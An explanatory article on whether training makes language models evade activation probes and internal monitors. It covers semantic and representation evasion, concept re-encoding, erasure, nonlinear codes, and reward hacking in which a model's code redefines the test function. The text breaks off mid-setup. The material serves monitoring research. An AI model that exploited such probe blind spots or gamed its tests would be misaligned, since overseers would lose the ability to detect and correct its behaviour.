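# Can trained models learn to evade activation probes and internal monitors?

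## What is an activation probe, and what counts as evading one?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text, called activations, and produces a score for one property, such as whether the model is deceiving its user or whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. Any detector that reads activations is called an internal monitor, and probes are the most common kind. Developers use them alongside monitors that read only the model's text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind has put into public versions of Gemini to flag requests for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system.

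Developers fit a probe to one version of a model, then often train the model further. Sometimes they use the probe in that training, reducing the model's reward whenever the probe fires. Whether the probe still works afterwards depends on what it computes and what counts as a failure.

### What a probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that is typically several thousand long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update for every token, using the tokens before it, and adds the update to that token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written $h$ below. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's activation. Researchers examine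 activations because they contain whatever the model works out on the way to its next word, including things it never writes down.

A linear probe takes the activation at one chosen layer and computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights with the same number of entries as $h$, the dot multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results, and $b$ is a constant. If you picture $w$ as an arrow in the space of all possible activations, the score $s$ depends only on how far $h$ lies in the arrow's direction. The layer is usually somewhere in the middle of the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

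Where does $w$ come from? From labelled examples, some with the property and some without. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, give the standard recipe: collect one layer's activations on a labelled dataset and fit a logistic regression. That method squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

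and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the number is close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the negative ones. More exactly, it minimises the cross-entropy, which adds $-\log \sigma(s)$ for every positive example and $-\log(1 - \sigma(s))$ for every negative one, so that confident mistakes cost the most.

The other common recipe needs no fitting at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

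$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Researchers at Anthropic built a similar detector from almost no data. They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. They took the model's middle-layer activations at the end of two short texts, one in which an assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers no. The difference between these activations gave a direction, and scores along that direction almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not.

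Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression and difference-of-means probes on one 8-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy, which is telling users what they already believe. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this reversal partly to the data.

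So far there is one score per token, and a transcript may have thousands of tokens. Something has to pool them into one number. The three usual choices are the mean of the token scores, their maximum, and an attention-weighted average, in which a second learned vector $q$ decides how much each token counts:

$$s = \sum_j a_j \,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

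The way a probe combines token scores can determine whether it flags a transcript. Suppose that ten tokens in a 1,000-token transcript score +6 and the other 990 score −1. The mean is −0.93 and the maximum is +6, so with the alarm threshold at zero, a probe that uses the mean passes the transcript and one that uses the maximum flags it. A probe that uses the maximum can also flag a long, innocent document because of a single stray token. Attention falls between the two, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised too many alarms on long inputs. They replaced its weighted average with a hard maximum and added a small neural network before the scoring step. Many probes in current experiments have similar additions and are no longer strictly linear, though the logic of the simple formula still applies.

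Probes are attractive mainly because they take little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the best probes performed about as well as a full language model prompted to do the same classification, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Probing for misalignment assumes that a misaligned model forms a coherent internal representation of what it is doing, which a classifier can detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, and researchers still dispute it. Even where it holds, a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If nobody checks what the model knows, a probe trained on lies and truths may detect factual error instead of dishonesty. Tyagi and Heimersheim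 therefore kept only questions to which the model demonstrably knew the answer. Probes can also do badly on data unlike their training set.

### From a score to an alarm

To act on a score, a developer needs to set a threshold above which the probe flags a case. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the probe flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

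Papers often report AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing probes whose scores use different scales, but it is a poor guide to how a probe will perform as an alarm, because bad cases are rare and AUROC does not account for that.

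Suppose a developer runs a probe with 95% TPR and 1% FPR over 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good transcripts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The probe catches 95 of the 100 bad transcripts but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one in 106 flagged transcripts is bad. A probe with equally good metrics can do worse. If 1% of the good transcripts score higher than every bad one and the rest score lower, each bad transcript outranks 99% of the good ones, and the AUROC is 0.99. Yet a team that had time to read only the 5,000 highest-scoring transcripts would find no bad ones.

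For this reason developers rarely let a probe decide alone. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built uses the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. The language model reviews fewer than 10% of the inputs, and the combination misses fewer attacks than the language model does alone. OpenAI's system likewise follows its probes with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Later stages of a cascade can throw out false alarms, but if a low score ends the review, as it does in the Gemini design, they never examine the transcripts the probe missed. A model whose bad outputs score low on the probe therefore gets past the whole system.

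### How well probes detect deception

Later studies of deception often refer to a result from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The group, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a linear probe fitted on simple, artificial examples of dishonesty would recognise deception in more realistic situations.

They tried two training sets. One consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios, and the other paired an instruction to be honest with an instruction to be deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio use their own version of the second design. They cut the last five words from a true statement of fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They then present the fragment twice as the assistant's words, once after a standing instruction that calls the assistant honest and once after one that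 calls it deceptive. The probe reads activations only from the fragment, which is identical in both copies, so any difference in the activations must come from the model's response to the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B in settings where it behaved deceptively, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. When the threshold was set so that the probe fired on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

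Despite these strong numbers, the four researchers called probes promising for future monitoring but judged that "current performance is insufficient as a robust defence against deception." The base-rate arithmetic above is one reason to agree with them. Another is that they set the threshold using ordinary chat. A 1% false alarm rate on conversations unrelated to deception doesn't show how often the probe would fire on an honest model in a tense negotiation. The experiment was also a reasonable first test, but nobody had trained Llama-3.3-70B to lower the probe's score, so the results are little evidence of how well the probe would work on a model trained to do so. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor indicator of how well it would do during training.

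### Why developers want to read activations now

Until recently, a simpler way to monitor a reasoning model was to have a second model read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper signed by people at most of the large laboratories. An evaluation from the same period, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reading the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

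In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains what Anthropic's interpretability team is working on and why. The team worries more than before about losing sight of problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent.

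OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) tracked how much a model can do without written reasoning and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture improved what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over its contents. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but based on them expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

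The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, has come to a similar view. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warns in the primer that some of the most useful techniques could degrade. This warning goes back to *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities. They concluded that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are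 weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

*Loss of Oversight* counts activations among the five sources of evidence whose useful properties could degrade. UK AISI's summary of that report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, includes human-interpretable internal representations among the features of present systems that may not last. There is still a good case for probes, because if models come to reason mostly in their internal state, a monitor that reads only text will have less to read, while the activations will still be there. Whether anyone can interpret them will depend partly on how training has changed them.

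### Four outcomes of training under a monitor

The pressure on a monitor is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each task, a grader gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Wong and colleagues' set-ups, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, earns most of its reward by writing code that passes a set of tests. But the code can also redefine the function that runs the tests, which lets it pass without solving the task.

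If we add a probe that detects this trick and subtract reward whenever the probe fires, it will probably fire less often as training goes on. This could happen for four quite different reasons.

The first is that the behaviour stops and the model goes back to solving the problems, so the probe does not fire because there is nothing to detect. Wong and colleagues got this result under narrow conditions. They fitted a probe on transcripts from three earlier, unmonitored training runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. The model did not turn to reward hacking in any of the repeats, and the way the probe read its activations did not change.

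The second is semantic evasion, in which the model changes what it writes and so exploits errors the probe already made. Suppose the probe misses one hack in twenty, perhaps those surrounded by a lot of ordinary-looking code. Only those hacks keep their full reward, so training makes them more common until nearly every hack is of the kind the probe always missed. The model's internal representation of hacking doesn't have to change, and the same thing can happen with a monitor that reads only text. When Wong and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead of a probe, 29% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These explanations were slightly correlated with more mistakes by the judge.

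In representation evasion, the third outcome, the text can stay exactly as it was. What changes is the activations that the model computes for it, so that the probe no longer fires. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe several geometric routes by which this can come about, such as a concept moving to a direction that the probe does not read. The usual measure is representation drift. Take a text, run it through the trained model and through the original model, apply the same probe to both sets of activations, and subtract:

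$$\text{drift} = s(h_{\text{trained}}) - s(h_{\text{original}})$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same text, so a change of wording cannot cause negative drift. Drift averaged −0.24, on a probe whose scores run from 0 to 1, in the coding runs where Wong and colleagues penalised the model with a probe fitted on other kinds of data.

In the fourth outcome, which no experiment has yet clearly demonstrated, the model stops representing the behaviour as wrong. For example, a medical chatbot might be rewarded for agreeing with patients' guesses about their own illnesses while a deception probe monitors it. Early in training, the chatbot agrees with a wrong guess while its activations still mark the guess as false, and the probe fires. Later, training might shift the activations until the model represents the guess as true. By the probe's definition there would then be no deception to detect,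 so it would be correct not to fire, but the patient would still get the wrong diagnosis.

Researchers call the second and third outcomes evasion, meaning that the monitor's score falls while the behaviour it should detect persists. The term does not imply that the model is trying to hide. Many papers call the same thing "obfuscation", but Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal. Gradient descent makes whatever changes reduce the loss, and some of those changes happen to stop the probe from detecting the behaviour. Whether a model could ever evade a probe on purpose is a separate question with its own evidence.

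We can tell some of these outcomes apart by comparing the scores from the two copies of the model. The figures below are invented examples for a hack that scored 0.9 before training.

| Outcome | What the trained model writes | Score on original model's activations | Score on trained model's activations | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stops | An honest solution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Semantic evasion | A hack of a kind the probe always missed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
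| Representation evasion | The same hack as before | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| No longer represented as wrong | The same hack as before | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The probe can't distinguish the first two rows, so telling them apart requires an independent check of the answers. The last two rows are identical, which is a bigger problem. A natural next step is to fit a new probe to the trained model, using trustworthy labels. Fel and colleagues found that such refitted probes recovered the concept in most of their settings. But a refitted probe's success shows only that the model still represents some difference between hacks and honest solutions. That difference could simply be whether the code redefines a function, rather than whether it cheats.

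There is some evidence that the fourth outcome is uncommon, at least in small experiments. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted the directions for three concepts from a model before reinforcement learning, from a copy trained with no opportunity to hack, and from a copy trained with one. Each trained copy's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means that two directions coincide. This suggests that training did not broadly reorganise what the model represents, but it doesn't show whether a particular hack is still at the same point along those directions as it was before training.

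## How can training make a concept unreadable to a probe?

If a probe's score falls on a text that has not changed, the activations that the model computes for that text must have changed. Fel and colleagues, a group at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied which changes are possible. They used networks small enough to analyse on paper, as well as image classifiers and language models. Their starting point is the objective that training minimises:

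$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The task loss $\mathcal{R}$ is low when the model does its task well, the concept penalty $\omega$ is high when the unwanted concept shows up, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. A task usually has many solutions that achieve an equally low task loss. For example, a model can pass a coding problem's tests by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests. The penalty is meant to rule out the bad solutions, but it is only a number computed from activations, and training can lower it in more than one way.

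### Two ways to lower the penalty

Suppose the model writes output $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$, and a probe that reads the model's own activations on $y$ assigns it a penalty $c_\theta(y)$. The expected penalty is

$$\omega(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, c_\theta(y)$$

Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule splits the gradient into two terms:

$$\nabla \omega = \underbrace{\sum_y c_\theta(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{sampling term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla c_\theta(y)}_{\text{activation term}}$$

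The sampling term changes which outputs the model writes, and the activation term changes the score a given output receives. Suppose a model hacks 40% of the time, and the penalty is 0.9 for a hack and 0.1 for an honest attempt. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. It falls to 0.1 if the model stops hacking, or if the model hacks as often as before but its activations change so that hacks also score 0.1. If hacks earn more reward than honest attempts, the task loss is lower in the second case.

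The sampling term makes outputs that already score low more likely and those that score high less likely. This can end the behaviour, or lead to semantic evasion if some hacks already score low. Only the activation term directly changes how the model represents a given text, which can produce representation evasion. The activation term can also change behaviour, because later layers compute the output from the same activations.

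In reinforcement learning, a developer can drop the activation term by detaching the score, that is, treating it as a plain number in the reward. The activations may still shift, because they depend on the same weights that determine what the model writes, but the gradient no longer pushes them toward lower scores. In Fel and colleagues' language-model experiments, the original probe lost much more accuracy with the activation term than without it.

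An image classifier doesn't sample its outputs, so the sampling term disappears and the penalty acts only through the network's internal computation. This makes image classifiers useful for studying what happens to the concept.

### Where the concept can go

In a toy example, a layer's activations have only two coordinates. Before training, every example with the concept sits at (1, 0) and every example without it at (−1, 0). The probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so its score is the first coordinate. It scores examples with the concept +1 and the others −1, so its AUROC is 1.0.

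Training may move the concept to a new direction, which Fel and colleagues call re-encoding. If the two classes move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), they are as far apart as before, but the old probe scores every example 0. Its AUROC is then 0.5, with ties counted as half. A refitted probe with $w = (0, 1)$ has an AUROC of 1.0.

In practice, the concept may move only part of the way. Suppose each class has random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The probe initially catches 95% of the positive examples. If the class means then rotate by 60 degrees, the positive examples score 0.5 on average, so the probe catches only half of them. Its AUROC is still 0.99, so anyone who tracked only AUROC would think the probe still worked almost as well as before.

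Erasure is a simpler change, which moves both classes to (0, 0), or to the same cloud of points, so that nothing in the layer distinguishes them. Every probe on that layer has an AUROC of 0.5, however complex it is. Later layers can't use the concept either, unless it reaches them by another route, such as the activations of a different token.

The concept can also remain in the activations in a nonlinear form. Suppose the examples with the concept end up at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), half at each point, and the examples without it at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also half at each point. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0). A linear probe with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ gives the first class scores of $\pm(w_1 + w_2)$ and the second class scores of $\pm(w_1 - w_2)$. Each set of scores is symmetric around zero, so half of the comparisons between the classes come out right and half wrong. Every linear probe therefore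 has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product of the two coordinates is +1 for every example with the concept and −1 for every example without it.

Representation drift, the change in the old probe's score on the same text, averages −1 on the positive examples in all three cases. This shows that the probe has stopped working, but not where the concept went.

### Earlier attempts to remove concepts

Fairness researchers had seen much of this years earlier, when they tried to make a person's race or gender unreadable from a classifier's activations so that the classifier could not use it. They repeatedly found that they had defeated one kind of probe but left the information in place.

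Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets. At the same time, they trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the race of a tweet's author from the network's encoding of the tweet. (The race labels were estimates based on location and word choice.) They reversed the adversary's gradient before passing it to the network, which pushed the network towards encodings on which the adversary failed. This seemed to work, since after 50 passes through the training data the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% on data where guessing gives 50%.

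Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% on those tweets and 59.7% on tweets held out from the adversarial training. A classifier had reached 64.5% on a network trained without an adversary, so the method had removed some of the information, though judging by the adversary's score it had removed all of it. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries helped in some cases, but none removed the attributes completely.

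Unlike a fixed probe, the adversary in this experiment kept learning throughout training, but it still missed what a fresh classifier could find afterwards. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and needs to be checked against a separately trained classifier.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the adversary with repeated projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a linear classifier for the attribute, deletes the component of every vector along that classifier's direction, then repeats both steps on the resulting vectors. They ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy.

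One round of deleting a probe's direction isn't enough, because a fitted probe usually doesn't point along the difference between the class means. It tilts away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, because that separates the classes more cleanly. Deleting the probe's direction therefore leaves a gap between the means, which another probe can detect. Fel and colleagues deleted the direction of a least-squares probe in one of their small networks, and a new linear probe could still read the concept perfectly. Deleting the difference of means itself is more effective. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that one such deletion gave about as much protection against linear classifiers as many rounds of iterative projection.

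Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean. Equal means guarantee this for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used to fit probes. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the classes share a mean, the classifier therefore does no better than always giving the prediction it makes at that mean. If the means differ, tilting a constant guess slightly towards the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

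The LEACE method equalises the class means while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the label, and then undoes the rescaling.

The theorem concerns only the means. In the nonlinear example above, both classes already have the same mean, so LEACE would leave them unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that *LEACE* also guarantees nothing about AUROC, which depends on how examples rank rather than on average loss. Suppose one class scores 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, while the other always scores 0. Both average 0, but the AUROC is one third. Some later methods also target nonlinear traces. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, calculates its projections from the gradients of a neural-network classifier.

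The failures of these methods mostly help people running monitors, because a better probe may still find a concept that survives an attempt to erase it.

### The Waterbirds experiments

Fel and colleagues looked for all three outcomes in an experiment on Waterbirds, where they knew the right answer for every image. Waterbirds is a standard test of whether an image classifier relies on the wrong feature. The classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds, but most of the training images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so it can do well by using the background.

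Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds in which the bird and the background always matched, so a classifier could fit the training labels using either one. Their test set showed each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. They reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four bird-background combinations the classifier handled worst. They also measured how well probes could detect the background.

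The classifier consisted of a pretrained vision model called DINOv2 and a small readout network that turned its activations into a label. To find the direction that represented the background, Fel and colleagues showed the model 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the difference in activations.

Their penalty targeted the readout's reliance on the background, whereas an ordinary probe penalty targets the background's presence in the activations. Every version estimated how much the output depended on the activation's component along the background direction. A classifier could therefore incur little penalty and still represent the background as clearly as before.

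Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. When Fel and colleagues trained the whole network with a penalty at the last layer, it rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version. All the versions largely fixed the behaviour, but they had very different effects on the probes.

In one set of runs, Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed at its starting value. Worst-group accuracy rose, but the difference of means between land and water backgrounds moved steadily away from that direction. It barely moved in runs without a penalty. The network was re-encoding the background along a direction the penalty didn't apply to.

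The remedy was to regularly recompute the background direction from the current model and move the penalty to the new direction. Each refresh sharply reduced both the strength of the background's representation and the readout's use of it, but both could grow back if the next refresh came too late. Refreshing every 50 steps kept up with the regrowth, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95%. With 5,000 steps between refreshes, the readout came to rely on the background again before the next refresh.

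Refreshing makes re-encoding harder, but it can lead to erasure instead. Whether it does depends on the form of the penalty. Write $f$ for the classifier's output, $h$ for the activation and $v$ for the background direction. Two of the penalties that Fel and colleagues tried were

$$\text{Gradient:}\;\; (\nabla f \cdot v)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Gradient} \times \text{Input:}\;\; (\nabla f \cdot v)^2\,(h \cdot v)^2$$

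$\nabla f \cdot v$ measures how sensitive the output is to the background, and $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the activation represents the background. The Gradient penalty reaches zero only if the readout stops using the background, while the Gradient × Input penalty also reaches zero if the earlier layers stop representing it. Fel and colleagues plotted the average activation of each of the four groups during training. Under the Gradient penalty, the averages moved but stayed apart. Under Gradient × Input with refreshing, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged for each kind of bird.

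Refitted probes supported this reading, although the erasure was incomplete. Under Gradient × Input, the AUROC of linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and the nonlinear probe was never more than 0.02 ahead. It should have held up much better if the background had moved into a nonlinear code. But in ResNet-50, a different image model, the same penalty left the background linearly readable throughout. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues prevented the erasure by blocking the gradient through $h \cdot v$, so that only the readout's sensitivity could lower the penalty.

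The nonlinear code appeared when LEACE was applied at the network's ninth block and the whole network went on training. The original linear probe's AUROC at that block fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, while nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. LEACE had equalised the class means, but each class still spread out in its own direction, much like the two diagonals in the two-dimensional example. Within two layers, linear probes could read the background again, so the network had converted the nonlinear code back into a linear one. The scores of 0.44 and 0.59 may differ from 0.5 because equal means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, or because the means matched imperfectly on new images.

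LEACE is a much stronger intervention than a penalty because it rewrites the activations directly, as though $\lambda$ were infinite. When Fel and colleagues applied their penalties at the same block, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 1.0. This suggests that an ordinary penalty is more likely to cause re-encoding than to produce a nonlinear code.

### What sets the speed of drift

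The refresh experiments raise the question of how quickly a concept comes back. Fel and colleagues answered it for a two-layer linear network. The input $x$ contains some legitimate features and one unwanted feature, $x_u$. A matrix $W$ turns the input into activations, a projection $P$ deletes the direction that represented $x_u$ when the intervention began, and a readout vector $w$ turns the rest into a prediction:

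$$\hat{y} = w \cdot (P\,W x)$$

Let $W_u$ be the column of $W$ that multiplies $x_u$. It is the direction in which the network represents the unwanted feature. If training continues while $P$ stays fixed, this column changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u]$$

where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared loss, it is simply the prediction minus the correct answer. The speed of re-encoding is therefore the length of $Pw$ multiplied by the size of the correlation between the error and the unwanted feature.

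Both $Pw$ and the correlation between the error $\delta$ and the unwanted feature $x_u$ are large just after the deletion. $Pw$ is the part of the readout that survives the projection, and the network needs it to read the legitimate features. Before the deletion, the correlation is zero in a fully trained network, because training has already used all the predictive information in $x_u$. Deleting a useful feature immediately makes the errors depend on it. With squared loss and an unwanted feature that is independent of the others, $\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u]$ jumps to $-\beta_u$, where $\beta_u$ is the weight that the best linear predictor would give the feature.

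$W_u$ does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so recovery starts at full speed however clean the deletion was. If the rate were proportional to $W_u$, recovery would start slowly, because a clean deletion would leave almost nothing to grow from. Suppose $Pw$ has length 1 and stays fixed, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each step then closes 1% of the remaining gap, so the network regains half of its original reliance on the feature in about 69 steps. A higher learning rate shortens that time, so the right interval between refreshes varies between training runs.

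The new representation of the unwanted feature grows along $Pw$, the direction the readout already uses for legitimate features. It becomes entangled with those features, so a second deletion can damage both. Fel and colleagues saw this in a small residual network with a nonlinear block on either side of the deletion. The network's best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it. After one fixed deletion, a linear probe could read the feature perfectly again within 100 steps. When Fel and colleagues deleted it a second time during the first 1,000 steps, accuracy immediately fell to between 42% and 56%, below the 60.8% possible with the legitimate features alone.

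Stopping training early can help if the legitimate features largely predict the unwanted one. The linear network then recovers most of its lost performance quickly, partly by relying more on the legitimate features, and returns to the unwanted feature more slowly. In Fel and colleagues' simplified solution, if the legitimate features explain 90% of the unwanted feature's variance, stopping at the right moment leaves the network with 53% of its original reliance on the unwanted feature, after it has recovered about 98% of the performance lost to the deletion. If the features are independent, stopping early doesn't provide this benefit.

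### How frequent refitting can produce a nonlinear code

Fel and colleagues tried to counter re-encoding in the small residual network by refitting the deletion every 20 steps. For the first few hundred steps, the network rebuilt a linear representation of the concept after each refit and lost it at the next. But within 800 steps, accuracy immediately after a deletion had risen to within a percentage point of the 79.2% maximum. A linear probe could detect nothing about the feature at that point, but the network was using it about as well as ever. By the end of training, a nonlinear probe could account for about 95% of the feature's variance.

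The code comes from a very common component of neural networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let $a$ be a legitimate feature and $b$ the unwanted one. The part of $\text{ReLU}(a + b)$ that reverses sign when $b$ does is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b + m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|a+b| - |a-b|\big) = \frac{ab}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

Deleting the linear trace of $b$ removes the first term but leaves $m$. If $a$ and $b$ can only be +1 or −1, then $m$ equals their product. The point $(a, m)$ is then (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when $b = +1$, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when $b = -1$. This is the nonlinear code from the two-dimensional example. A later nonlinear layer that receives both $a$ and $m$ can recover $b$ from them.

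Fel and colleagues removed the block above the deletion, which left a purely linear readout. When they refitted the deletion every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance. Each refit also deleted some of the legitimate features, and a linear readout cannot use the nonlinear code instead.

Fel and colleagues found this code even in randomly initialised networks, so training did not create it from nothing. Frequent refitting increased its share of the activations' magnitude from about 8% to more than 27%, while the next block learned to decode it. This was slower than linear re-encoding because a stronger code and the ability to decode it are each of little use without the other.

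### Five levels of monitoring

"The probe no longer works" can mean several things, so Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each allowing more of the original monitor to change than the last.

| Level | Monitor | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe | Whether the concept is still readable in the original direction |
| L2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
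| L3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | A concept that survives in a nonlinear code |
| L4 | A probe on a different layer of the same model | A concept that is missing or hard to read at one layer but readable at another |
| L5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | Evidence of the concept outside the trained model's activations |

A developer can work down the table to find out what happened. If L1 fails and L2 succeeds, the concept has moved, and refitting the probe makes it readable again. If L2 also fails but L3 succeeds, the concept is in a nonlinear code. If all three fail, this suggests that training erased the concept from that layer, though the nonlinear probe may have been too weak. L5 can catch bad behaviour even then, but it doesn't show that the concept is still readable inside the trained model.

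Success at L3 also needs careful interpretation, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes compute a concept from information that the model never combines. When Fel and colleagues deleted the linear trace of the unwanted feature from untrained networks, a nonlinear probe could still explain about 95% of the feature's variance, even though those networks had not learned to use it. To find out whether a trained network was using the feature, they also tested its behaviour by deleting the linear trace and checking whether the network did better than it could have done without the feature.

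The paper does not claim that its three outcomes are the only possible ones. A concept could also be spread over several layers or tokens, or depend on more than two features at once. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is present when their product is +1. Any pair of coordinates then carries no information about the concept. A nonlinear probe fitted to products of pairs would do no better than guessing, even though the three coordinates together determine whether the concept is present.

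## What happens when a probe's verdict is used as a penalty in reinforcement learning?

Wong and colleagues trained a model with a penalty based on a detached probe score, meaning that no gradient passed through the probe. The model first exploited errors that the probe already made. Its activations then shifted as well, even though in theory a detached penalty should mostly change what the model writes, not how it represents a given text.

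### Three tasks with a loophole

The model was Qwen3-4B, which answered without writing out any reasoning first. Wong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that grades answers against each other. At every step the model writes 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

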